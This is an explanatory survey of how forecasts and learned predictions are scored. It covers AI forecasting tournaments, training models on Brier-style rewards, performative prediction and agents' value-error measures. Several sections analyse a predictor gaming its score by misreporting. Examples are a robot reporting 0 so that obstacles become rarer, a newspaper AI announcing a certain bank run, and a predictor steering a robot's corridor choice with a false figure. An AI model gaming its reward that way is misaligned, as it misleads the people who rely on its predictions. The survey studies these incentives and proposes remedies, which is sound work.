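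Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced this index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. They first called it strictly proper but soon withdrew the claim. For a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score.

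Metaculus's seasonal tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' predictions from the bots. The professionals' team won by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 ahead to 2.37 behind. In the summer tournament mentioned earlier, their lead was only 0.26 points. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer, according to Wilson.

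Bots have also done well in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest, where they held five of the top ten places in August. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such contests to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has caught up with the best people. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

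Betting tests whether a model has information that market prices don't already reflect. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That would be hard to do by copying prices, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI system on US interest rate decisions from November 2024, in which the system only equalled the market. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based forecasts.

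In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged that by November 2026 specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind. It is less clear how well AI does on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. These are also harder to score, because if the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

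### Training models on their scores

Developers can also use a proper score to train a model. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did this with about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. Most questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister, had a name or a place as the answer. The model answered each question several times, each time giving its best guess and a probability q that the guess was right. Training made the answers with above-average rewards for that question more likely.

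Part of the reward came from a version of the Brier score. Here higher is better, and the model receives 1 − (1 − q)² if its guess is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the guess has a probability b of being right, the expected reward is

$$b\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-b)q^2 = b^2 - (q-b)^2$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. Its expected reward is then b², so it also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

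On hard questions, however, b² rewards the model very little for finding a better guess. If it finds one with a 4 per cent chance of being right instead of 2 per cent, its expected reward rises by only 0.0012. With a reward of 1 for every correct guess, the expected reward would rise by 0.02, but it wouldn't depend on q, so the model would gain nothing by stating its confidence honestly. Consistent with this, Chandak and colleagues found that training on the Brier score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, and that training on accuracy alone harmed its calibration, so they combined the two. If the two are added together, the model still gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly.

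Chandak and colleagues also tried to avoid leakage. They used a fixed news archive instead of a search engine, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question resolved. They removed wording that revealed the answer, and found that training without this step made the model worse at forecasting. They trained the model on events up to April 2025, when its original developer released it, and tested it on events from May to August.

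The trained model had only 8 billion parameters, but its accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of much larger commercial models. Its long-range predictions also became more consistent.

Some of this improvement may not be due to better forecasting. Paleka and colleagues point out that training on past events also teaches a model what happened. For example, a model that has learned who won an election can easily answer a question about who won the earlier primaries. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this, but then the model trains only on short-range forecasts, because its training already covers events up to the latest question.

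Testing on later events doesn't completely solve this problem. Before training, the model usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future. It learned about many events in 2024 and early 2025 from the training questions, and this more recent knowledge could have helped it predict events the following summer. But its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, which recent news alone can't easily explain.

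Wrongly recorded outcomes also affect training. Chandak and colleagues used another language model to decide whether each guess matched the correct answer. When they checked its decisions by hand, at least 95 per cent were right. If it wrongly rejected 5 per cent of correct guesses, a forecasting model that was certain of its answer would learn to report 95 per cent confidence.

Commercial forecasters now also train their own models. In July 2026, three systems from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions from data series. These systems combined models Torchcast had trained with models anyone can buy, so their ranking doesn't show how much the training helped.

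## What happens to a score when the prediction changes the outcome?

Proper scores reward honesty only if the prediction doesn't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in his 1956 work on proper scores (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). The assumption often fails when somebody acts on the prediction. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases can lead to measures that prevent them.

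An agent that acts on its own predictions has the same problem. Suppose a robot crossing a busy hall predicts the chance that someone will step into its path. The higher its prediction, the more slowly it drives, which gives people more time to get in the way. Let the actual chance be f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p when the robot predicts p.

A report is self-consistent if it is still correct after it has had its effect, so that f(p) = p. Here the only such report is 0.4. But the expected Brier score is

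$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + \big(1-f(p)\big)p^2 = (0.2+0.5p)(1-2p) + p^2 = 0.2 + 0.1p$$

The p² terms cancel and leave a line that rises with p, so the best report is 0. Splitting the score into the event's own uncertainty and the penalty for misreporting shows why:

| Report | Actual chance | Uncertainty | Misreporting penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
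| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Claiming that nobody will ever step out worsens the score by 0.04, because somebody still does one time in five. But the claim also makes the event rarer and easier to predict, which improves the score by 0.08. The logarithmic score has the same flaw in a milder form. A forecaster does best under it by reporting about 0.18, which makes the actual chance about 0.29.

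### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence their own targets "performative" and distinguishes two properties one might want in them. A prediction is stable if no other prediction would score better on the outcomes this one brings about. It is optimal if it has the best expected score when each prediction is scored on the outcomes it would bring about itself. In the hall, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

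Retraining can lead to a stable prediction. Suppose the robot starts by reporting 0, and its engineers periodically replace its report with the frequency they just observed. The report goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, halving its distance from 0.4 each time. It converges because changing the report changes the frequency by only half as much. If the actual chance were instead 1 minus the report, a report of 0.2 would lead to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and so on, even though a report of 0.5 would match the resulting chance. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss is well enough behaved and outcomes aren't too sensitive to the model, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

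Whether an optimal or a stable model is better depends on what the score measures. If the score is the money a bank loses on bad loans, the bank wants the optimal model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the optimal one. People who want a number they can believe need the stable model. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property implies the other in general.

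### How far can a score push the report?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take the second view and ask how far the best-scoring report is from the truth. For the Brier score and a yes/no event, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the error in the report, and the slope f′(p) is the strength of the report's influence. So a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent only if it is exactly one half or has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for smooth, strictly proper scores in general. If the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, such a report has zero probability of being self-consistent.

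If changing the report by one percentage point never changes the actual chance by more than L points, the error of the best report under the Brier score is at most L times that report's distance from one half. In the hall, L is 0.5 and the best report is 0, so the limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2. If L is below 1, the best report's distance from the self-consistent report is also limited, to at most the error limit divided by 1 − L. In the hall, this second limit is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4.

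A different proper score can make the error on a yes/no event as small as an evaluator likes, if the evaluator knows a limit on how much the prediction can influence the event. But every score that achieves this has very uneven stakes, as Oesterheld and colleagues prove. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error as small as the evaluator likes.

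They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average straight-line distance between the best report's probabilities and the true ones was 0.10. These were toy cases in which the report often had a lot of influence, so the figure is little guide to how large the errors would be for, say, a traffic forecast.

### When several reports are self-consistent

Honesty may not settle what to report. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of the prediction. The chance of a run is

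$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

so reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A self-consistent report that lies between two others never has the best score of the three, because scores favour predictable outcomes. But the Brier score is indifferent between probable calm and a probable run. If the AI may also misreport, its best option is to announce that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and gives an expected score of 0.054.

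Retraining would settle on 0.1 if it started below 0.6, and on 0.9 if it started above 0.6. Neither the score nor the retraining accounts for the depositors.

### Taking away the reward for influence

One remedy is to train the predictor as if its reports did not affect the outcome. After each crossing, training adjusts the prediction in the direction that would have improved its score, treating the outcome as fixed. A robot that reports 0 finds people in its way one time in five, so its report moves up on average. The upward and downward adjustments balance only at 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes already works this way and can be expected to lead to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions.

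Choosing or training a robot by its scores can still reward it for influencing the outcome. If engineers try several versions of the robot and keep the one with the best record, they will keep the one that reports 0, because it scores 0.20, which is better than the honest one's 0.24. Reinforcement learning that makes better-scoring reports more likely has the same effect. Chandak and colleagues trained their forecasting model in roughly this way, but on past events, which its answers couldn't change. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that a model trained only on historical data might still exploit any influence it has once deployed.

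Boeken and colleagues suggest changing the score instead. The robot gained by reducing the event's uncertainty, so they remove uncertainty from the score. Suppose the robot makes n crossings with the same report p, and people block it on a fraction o of them. Its score is then

$$(o-p)^2 - \frac{o(1-o)}{n-1}$$

where the second term corrects for chance variation in o. On average this equals (f(p) − p)², which is 0.04 for a report of 0 and zero for a report of 0.4, so honesty wins. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, which nobody can get for a one-off event such as an election. It also can't choose between the three self-consistent reports about the bank, since all of them average zero.

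### Predictions about actions not taken

Sometimes no report is self-consistent. Suppose a robot heading for a wall brakes only if it puts the chance of a collision above one half, and braking always works. Any report above one half makes the chance 0, and any other report makes it 1. (If the actual chance varied continuously with the report, there would have to be a self-consistent one.)

The robot can avoid this problem by making two predictions, a chance of 1 if it doesn't brake and 0 if it does. Both are correct whatever it then decides. More generally, if a report affects the outcome only through the choice of action, making the prediction conditional on the action removes that influence.

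But the robot takes only one action, so only one of the predictions gets a score. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm. In the robot's case, a delivery has a 50 per cent chance of arriving on time by the left corridor and 25 per cent by the right, and the robot takes whichever corridor its predictor rates higher. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the robot goes left and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead reports 20 per cent for the left corridor, the robot goes right. The expected score improves to 0.19, but the chance of arriving on time halves. The prediction for the right corridor is accurate, and the false one for the left is never tested because the robot doesn't go that way.

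A predictor may also steer the decision towards the action it knows most about. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and pays experts for improving on the current market prediction. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind prediction. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for her solar prediction.

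### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that strict honesty about every action is possible if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If it takes action a with probability r<sub>a</sub>, and the prediction for that action has an expected score of S<sub>a</sub>, the total expected score is

$$\sum_a r_a \times \frac{S_a}{r_a} = \sum_a S_a$$

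The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by changing them. In the corridor example, an honest predictor expects 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and one that reports 20 per cent for the left corridor expects 0.53. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if each one might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

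The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action it believes is bad, possibly the worst one. It can do so very rarely, but the score for an action taken once in a thousand times is multiplied by a thousand, so it takes a huge number of trials before the average score is reliable. Hudson also doubts that people could commit to taking a terrible action at random.

### Paying for results

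A decision maker who won't randomise can reward the predictor for good results as well as accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study rewards for an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will follow. They show that the proper ones amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a result is worth y to the decision maker, and the expert reports an expected value of m. One such reward, where higher is better, is

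$$my - \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

The expert would earn this reward by buying m shares at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. If the true expected value is μ, the expected reward is highest at m = μ, where it is μ²/2. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0. Recommending the left corridor then earns 0.125 on average and recommending the right corridor earns 0.031, so the expert recommends the left corridor and honestly reports 0.5. Doubling this formula gives the Brier-style reward that Chandak and colleagues used, except that the expert here recommends an action instead of choosing an answer.

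Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rewards can't strictly encourage honesty about anything in the predicted results beyond their expected value, such as how variable they are. Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming the decision maker knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some minimum. The decision maker can then add a proper score too small to outweigh that difference, so the expert still recommends the best action and also has a reason to report the full distribution of that action's results honestly.

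Hudson objects that somebody has to put a value on each outcome, which is hard outside simple cases. The expert also gains a stake in how the decision maker measures success, so the method can fail if the action changes the decision maker's values or their ability to report them honestly.

### Competing predictors

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each one relative to the others. With two, each predictor's score is its own Brier score minus the other's. An action whose outcome is easier to predict improves both Brier scores equally, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the robot towards it. For each action, the robot uses the more favourable prediction.

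Suppose both predictors report 20 per cent for the left corridor. The robot goes right, and their scores cancel. But either could do better by reporting the honest 50 per cent, because the robot would then go left and the honest predictor would beat the other by 0.09. If one exaggerates the right corridor's chances enough to send the robot there, it loses to an honest rival. Hudson proves that under this arrangement the robot always chooses the best action in equilibrium, and that no scoring method that treats all outcomes alike and all predictors alike can achieve this without being zero-sum.

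In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models to take account of their influence. Without competition, their accuracy across all the actions improved at first and then fell, and the decisions stopped getting better, while with competition both kept improving. Training with competition also removed steering from models that had already learned it. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) applies joint scoring to a decision maker with limited attention, who wants only the information needed to choose well.

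Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Without that assumption, a predictor can gain by lying. Suppose the chance of an on-time delivery is 50 per cent by the left corridor and 40 per cent by the right. Both predictors know the figure for the left, but one wrongly puts the right at 10 per cent. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the robot goes left and the two score equally. If it reports 51 per cent for the right, the robot goes right. Its forecast is then off by 11 points and its rival's by 30, so it scores better by about 0.08. In Hudson's simulations, two slightly different versions of one model stayed honest, but they differed far less than two independently built systems might.

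## How can an agent score predictions from its own experience?

We can score a forecast of rain by waiting to see whether it rains, but an agent can't check a predicted expected return this directly, because it experiences only one of the possible futures. For example, the robot that rolled forward with a discount of 0.5 had an expected return of 0.1, but the return on each run was either 0.25 or 0.

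Averaging the squared errors over many runs doesn't fully solve this, because the agent can't separate its own error from the variance of the return. In this example, an exact prediction of 0.1 has an average squared error of 0.015. A prediction that was off by about 0.12 would have the same average if the return never varied.

More experience may not reveal a prediction's true error. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) discusses a proof by Sutton and Barto that this error can differ between environments that produce identical data. For example, suppose one machine outputs 0 or 2 at random. Another has two hidden states, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 2, and it moves to a random state after each step. Both machines produce random sequences of 0s and 2s with the same probabilities. A prediction of 1 equals the first machine's expected next output,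 but it is off by 1 in both states of the second.

Comparing two predictions is easier than scoring one, because an agent can learn which is better without learning how good either one is. The variance of the return adds the same amount to both average squared errors, so it cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. On either machine, predicting 1 gives an average squared error 0.04 lower than predicting 1.2.

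### Waiting for the return

The most direct method is to store the signal and add it up later. Kearney and colleagues describe this as the empirical return error. The agent keeps a buffer of b values of the cumulant, computes

$$\tilde{G}_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{b-1} C_{t+b}$$

and subtracts the prediction it made at time t.

The buffer leaves out everything after step b. If the signal is always 1 and the discount is 0.99, the full return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a buffer of b steps recovers 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>b</sup>):

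| Steps in the buffer | Return recovered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 86.6 |
| 458 | 99.0 |

With a 100-step buffer, a correct prediction of 100 seems 37 too high and a prediction of 63 seems almost perfect. The agent is in effect scoring them against a different question, in which the discount drops to 0 after 100 steps. This matters much less with a small discount, since at 0.5 seven steps recover 99 per cent of the full return.

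An agent with a longer buffer waits longer to score each prediction. At ten steps per second, it waits about 46 seconds for 458 steps. By then it may have changed its weights many times, so the error it computes is for an earlier version of the predictor. It could instead apply its current weights to the stored situation, but the agent may already have learned from what happened next, so this would not be a fair test.

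Successive returns also share most of their terms. If the signal is independent from step to step and the discount is 0.99, 10,000 overlapping returns provide only roughly as much evidence about the average return as 50 independent ones.

Sometimes an agent never observes the complete return. In the maintenance problem that Yan and colleagues studied, the return is complete only when the machine fails, and many records stop before then. They used temporal-difference learning to train a model on these partial records. The model predicted remaining life and failure modes better than the same network trained on complete returns, especially when complete records were scarce. Temporal-difference learning is a good way to learn, but scoring predictions this way is risky because the later prediction that replaces the missing part of the return may contain the same mistake as the earlier one.

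### Errors count only where the agent goes

Even with an unlimited buffer, an agent can measure its errors only in situations it has visited. If μ(s) is the share of time it spends in situation s, v(s) is its prediction there and v<sub>π</sub>(s) is the true expected return, its mean squared value error is

$$\text{VE} = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\big(v(s) - v_\pi(s)\big)^2$$

Changing μ can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose the chance of touching a wall is 0.9 near walls and 0.1 in the open. One predictor is right in the open but predicts 0.5 near walls, and another is right near walls but predicts 0.3 in the open.

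| Time spent near walls | Value error, right in the open | Value error, right near walls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 20 per cent | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 50 per cent | 0.080 | 0.020 |

The predictors stayed the same while the robot's route changed. Kearney and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering, because the choice of experience determines which parts of the world count. They note that robots usually face far too many possible situations for a buffer to cover. A robot that uses its touch prediction to avoid walls makes the problem worse, since it collects less and less evidence about them.

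The weighting doesn't matter if the features are good enough for one predictor to be right everywhere. If the features are too coarse, the weighting helps determine which prediction has the smallest error, and that prediction can lead to a bad decision. In an example adapted from Eberhard and colleagues, an agent stands beside a corridor with nine positions. It receives a reward of -1 for entering the corridor, -1 for each further step, and +9 for leaving at the far end, so the whole trip is worth 0. Turning left instead gives a reward of +1 immediately, which is better.

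The agent can't tell the nine positions apart, so it makes one prediction for all of them. The remaining return rises from 1 at the entrance to 9 at the last position. If the agent always walks through the corridor, the prediction with the least squared error is the average, 5. Subtracting the penalty for entering leaves 4, so the agent chooses the corridor over the better option on the left. Eberhard and colleagues argue that the agent should instead use the value at the point where it enters, which is 1 here and leads to the correct choice.

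### Predictions about a different way of behaving

Stored returns can also come from the wrong behaviour. Suppose a robot predicts the return from rolling forward for ten steps, but at each step it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to roll forward or turn. Most of its stored returns come from runs with several turns, so they aren't outcomes of the policy the prediction is about.

Importance weighting lets an agent score predictions about one policy using experience from another. The agent multiplies each stored return by a ratio for every action it took, which is the action's probability under the policy it is predicting divided by its probability under the policy it followed. Suppose a robot rolls forward or turns with equal probability at each step, and it predicts the return from rolling forward for ten steps. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for rolling forward and 0 for turning, so a run of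 ten forward steps gets a weight of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 and any run with a turn gets 0. Runs of ten forward steps happen once in 1,024 attempts, so the weighted returns have the right average. The method works only if the robot has some chance of taking every action that the other policy might take.

The drawback is high variance. If rolling forward always gives a return of 1, the weighted return is 1,024 once in 1,024 runs on average and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1,023. The robot would need about 102,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.1, although a single run of always rolling forward would give the correct return of 1. A prediction about a single action needs only one ratio, so with the same coin, about 100 attempts would give the same precision.

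This kind of importance weighting also doesn't change where the runs begin. The robot still starts them in places its own behaviour takes it to, so those places still count more in the average error.

An agent could stop what it is doing and follow the other policy for a while. This becomes impractical with hundreds of policies, so White needed a measure that a robot could update at every step, whatever it was doing.

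### Checking each prediction against the next

Temporal-difference learning already compares successive predictions. Its error at each step is

$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma\,v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

where S<sub>t</sub> is the situation at time t. The Bellman error in a situation is the average of this temporal-difference error when the agent follows the policy in question from there:

$$\text{BE}(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\delta_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

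The Bellman error is zero in every situation only when the predictions equal the true expected returns. An agent can use it without a long buffer, and an off-policy agent needs only one importance ratio per step. To get a single figure, researchers square the Bellman error in each situation and average the squares, weighted by μ(s).

Averaging the squares of the individual errors δ instead can favour false predictions. Suppose a robot at a junction goes left or right at random, and then always touches a wall on the left and never on the right. With no discounting, the correct predictions are 0.5 at the junction, 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The squared error is 0.25 on the first step and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.125. If the robot still predicts 0.5 at the junction but predicts 0.75 on the left and 0.25 on the right, the squared error is 0.0625 on both steps, which halves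 the average. The false predictions score better because they reduce the unavoidable change in prediction when the robot leaves the junction.

An agent could avoid this by squaring the average error instead of averaging the squared errors. But to estimate that square without bias, it needs two independent next steps from the same situation, so that it can multiply their errors. In a simulator it could return to the situation and take a second step, but in the world it gets only one. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) calls this the double-sampling problem.

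Even an agent that knew its Bellman error exactly could misjudge how accurate its predictions are. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the size of the Bellman error is only weakly related to the distance from the true values, because mistakes on the two sides of the comparison can cancel. With a discount of 0.99, predictions that are 100 too high everywhere have a Bellman error of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1. Predictions that alternate between 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low from one step to the next also have a Bellman error of about 1 in size. The paper proves that, at this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

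Gaps in the data can make this worse. Suppose the signal is always 0, but the agent has recorded only one step, from a hallway to a room. If it predicts 99 in the hallway and 100 in the room, its error on that step is 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0. Both predictions should be 0, but the agent has no data showing that they are wrong.

Sutton and Barto identified a deeper problem, which is that the data may not determine the Bellman error at all. *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) restates their example, which has two processes:

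- In the first process there are two situations, A and B. A gives a signal of 0 and leads to B. From B, there is an even chance of a signal of 1 and a return to A, or a signal of −1 and another step in B.
- In the second process there are three situations, A, B and B′, and the agent can't distinguish B from B′. A gives a signal of 0 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability. B always gives 1 and leads to A. B′ always gives −1 and leads to B or B′ with equal probability.

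Both processes produce the same stream with the same probabilities: a 0 at A, then some number of −1s, then a 1. Suppose the agent predicts 0 everywhere. In the first process, this is exactly right, so the Bellman error is zero. In the second, the Bellman error is 1 in B and −1 in B′. The agent spends a third of its time in each of A, B and B′, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3.

The value error also depends on hidden facts, as the two machines showed, but the prediction that minimises it doesn't. The prediction that minimises the Bellman error can differ between processes that produce the same data. In the first process it is 0 everywhere, while in the second it approaches −1/2 for A and 0 for the other two as the discount approaches 1. An agent that sees only the stream can't know which of these to aim for. To avoid this problem, Eberhard and colleagues define two alternative measures,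 "value risk" and "Bellman risk", entirely from features and rewards. They prove that each measure is always the same for environments that produce the same data.

### What the features can still correct

The projected Bellman error is an older solution. It counts only the part of the Bellman error that the agent's features can express. For a learner that adds up weighted features, it is

$$\text{PBE} = \mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top\; \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]^{-1}\; \mathbb{E}[\delta x]$$

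where x is the list of feature values. The term E[δx] contains one number per feature, the average of the temporal-difference error multiplied by that feature. If no feature is related to the errors, all these numbers are zero, and so is the projected error. The middle term adjusts for the scale of the features and the overlap between them.

An agent can estimate every part of this formula from its own stream of experience. In the example with B and B′, predicting 0 everywhere has zero projected error in both processes, because errors of 1 and −1 cancel within a feature that B and B′ share. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* describes the projected error as the objective underlying temporal-difference learning.

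RUPEE, the Recent Unsigned Projected Error Estimate, is a running version for off-policy predictions that White introduced. Kearney and colleagues give the update in four lines. The first two set the weight β for new data:

$$\tau \leftarrow (1-\beta_0)\,\tau + \beta_0, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{\beta_0}{\tau}$$

If τ starts at 0, β is 1 on the first step and about 1/2 on the second, then gradually falls to the chosen value β<sub>0</sub>. This stops the starting value from distorting the early averages. Kearney and colleagues write that a higher β gives the average a longer horizon, but in this update a higher β shortens it, because older values lose weight faster.

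The third line updates a moving average:

$$\overline{\delta e} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\overline{\delta e} + \beta\,\delta e$$

Here e is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recently active features that also includes the importance ratios. Random errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so what remains is mostly systematic error. The last line turns it into a single number:

$$\text{RUPEE} \leftarrow \sqrt{\big|\,h^\top\, \overline{\delta e}\,\big|}$$

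The off-policy learning algorithm GTD(λ) already maintains the vector h, a second set of weights that estimates how the temporal-difference error depends on the features. Multiplying h by the moving average gives an estimate of the projected Bellman error, and taking the square root puts that estimate back on the scale of the predictions.

RUPEE therefore measures how much a prediction can still improve through learning, given its features. Suppose a robot spends half its time near walls, where the chance of contact is 0.9, and half elsewhere, where the chance is 0.1. If its only feature is a constant, it has to make the same prediction everywhere. If it predicts 0.3, its RUPEE settles near 0.2, because contact occurs half the time. Once it has learned to predict 0.5, RUPEE falls to about 0, although the prediction is still off by 0.4 in both places. A robot that can recognise walls and predicts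 0.8 near them and 0.2 elsewhere is off by only 0.1, but its RUPEE is 0.1. RUPEE is therefore unreliable for comparing predictors with different features. It is better suited to tracking one prediction over time, to see when more practice will stop helping.

White's Unexpected Demon Error measures how surprising an observation is to the agent. According to Kearney and colleagues, researchers have used such measures to detect faults. In general, these measures compare recent errors with their usual range. Suppose a prediction's errors normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the last 25 errors average 0.08, that is four standard errors from normal and may indicate a fault, such as a loose wheel. But low surprise isn't evidence of accuracy, because a prediction that has always been badly wrong in the same way produces no surprise.

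### Worlds larger than the agent

All these measures are easier to interpret if the agent eventually learns everything it needs and can stop. That is unlikely if the world contains far more than it can remember. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define an agent's error for this case as

$$\mathcal{L} = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[ d_{\text{KL}}\big( P(X_{t+1}\mid H_t)\,\big\|\,P(X_{t+1}\mid U_t)\big)\Big]$$

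H<sub>t</sub> is the full history of observations, and U<sub>t</sub> is what the agent has kept of it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence d<sub>KL</sub> is the extra logarithmic score from predicting the next observation with the agent's limited memory instead of the full history. The error is the long-run average of this extra score.

An agent's capacity limits how much information U<sub>t</sub> can hold about the past, so in a complex enough world even the best agent has an error above zero. In one class of worlds, an agent needs ten times the capacity to reduce the smallest possible error to a tenth.

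The world can also seem to change even when its rules stay the same. If a building is too big for a robot to remember, each return to a forgotten floor brings new information. Kumar and colleagues call a world non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep containing information about the future that the agent doesn't have. They split the error into forgetting, which is the loss of old information that would have helped with future predictions, and implasticity, which is the failure to take in new information that would have helped. Losing information that wouldn't have helped doesn't add to the error.

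An agent can't calculate this error because it would need to know the right probabilities given the full history. It can calculate its average logarithmic score, but that score also includes the world's unpredictability, which is an obstacle in the same way as the unknown variance of the return.

A simple case shows why a limited agent shouldn't stop learning. Suppose a robot predicts touch with a single weight and moves every 100 steps between a room where the chance of contact is 0.9 and one where it is 0.1. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a value error of 0.16. If the robot instead adjusts its prediction a tenth of the way towards each outcome, its average value error is only about 0.04, even though it has to relearn after every change of room.

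*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) measures this benefit by comparing a learning agent's prediction error with that of a copy that has stopped learning. An agent could make this comparison on its own stream, where the unavoidable randomness cancels. But the result depends on when the copy stopped learning. In the two rooms, continued learning reduces the error by about 0.28 compared with a copy frozen at 0.9, but by only 0.12 with one frozen at 0.5. The agents in the paper's experiments also chose their behaviour to increase this benefit, so they gained by seeking experiences that a frozen copy would predict badly. The benefit was hard to sustain with deep nonlinear networks, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as their capacity grew.

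Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested predictions in a small grid world whose rewards changed every 100 episodes. They split each prediction into a slow part that kept general knowledge and a fast part that was reset after each change. The split predictions had lower errors than ordinary temporal-difference learning, with or without resets. Errors were lowest when the two parts used different features. The split predictions also began with a lower error when an old task returned. Anand and Precup could measure these errors because they had built the grid and knew the true values. They also told the agents when the task changed. A robot in a building would not have the true values or be told when its task changed.

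In a changing world, a prediction score also means little unless the best achievable score is known. In Sun (2026), *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, an agent predicted changes in a maze where one observed change indicated the next 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 0.564 to 0.898 after 64 episodes, almost the maximum of 0.90. When the changes were unrelated, accuracy stayed near the maximum of 0.50 regardless of experience. At a location left out of training, an agent that pooled evidence from all locations still reached 0.898, while one that kept separate records for each location stayed near 0.566. Sun designed the maze and so knew the maximum, but the agent with separate records could not have learned from its own error rate that better predictions were possible.

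A running error lets an agent see how quickly it recovers after a change. But the error can rise because the robot has moved to a harder part of the building, its sensor has become noisier, or its learning algorithm has stopped adapting well. Starting a new learner on the same stream can help separate these explanations. If the new learner soon has a lower error than the old one, the old one has probably lost some of its ability to learn.

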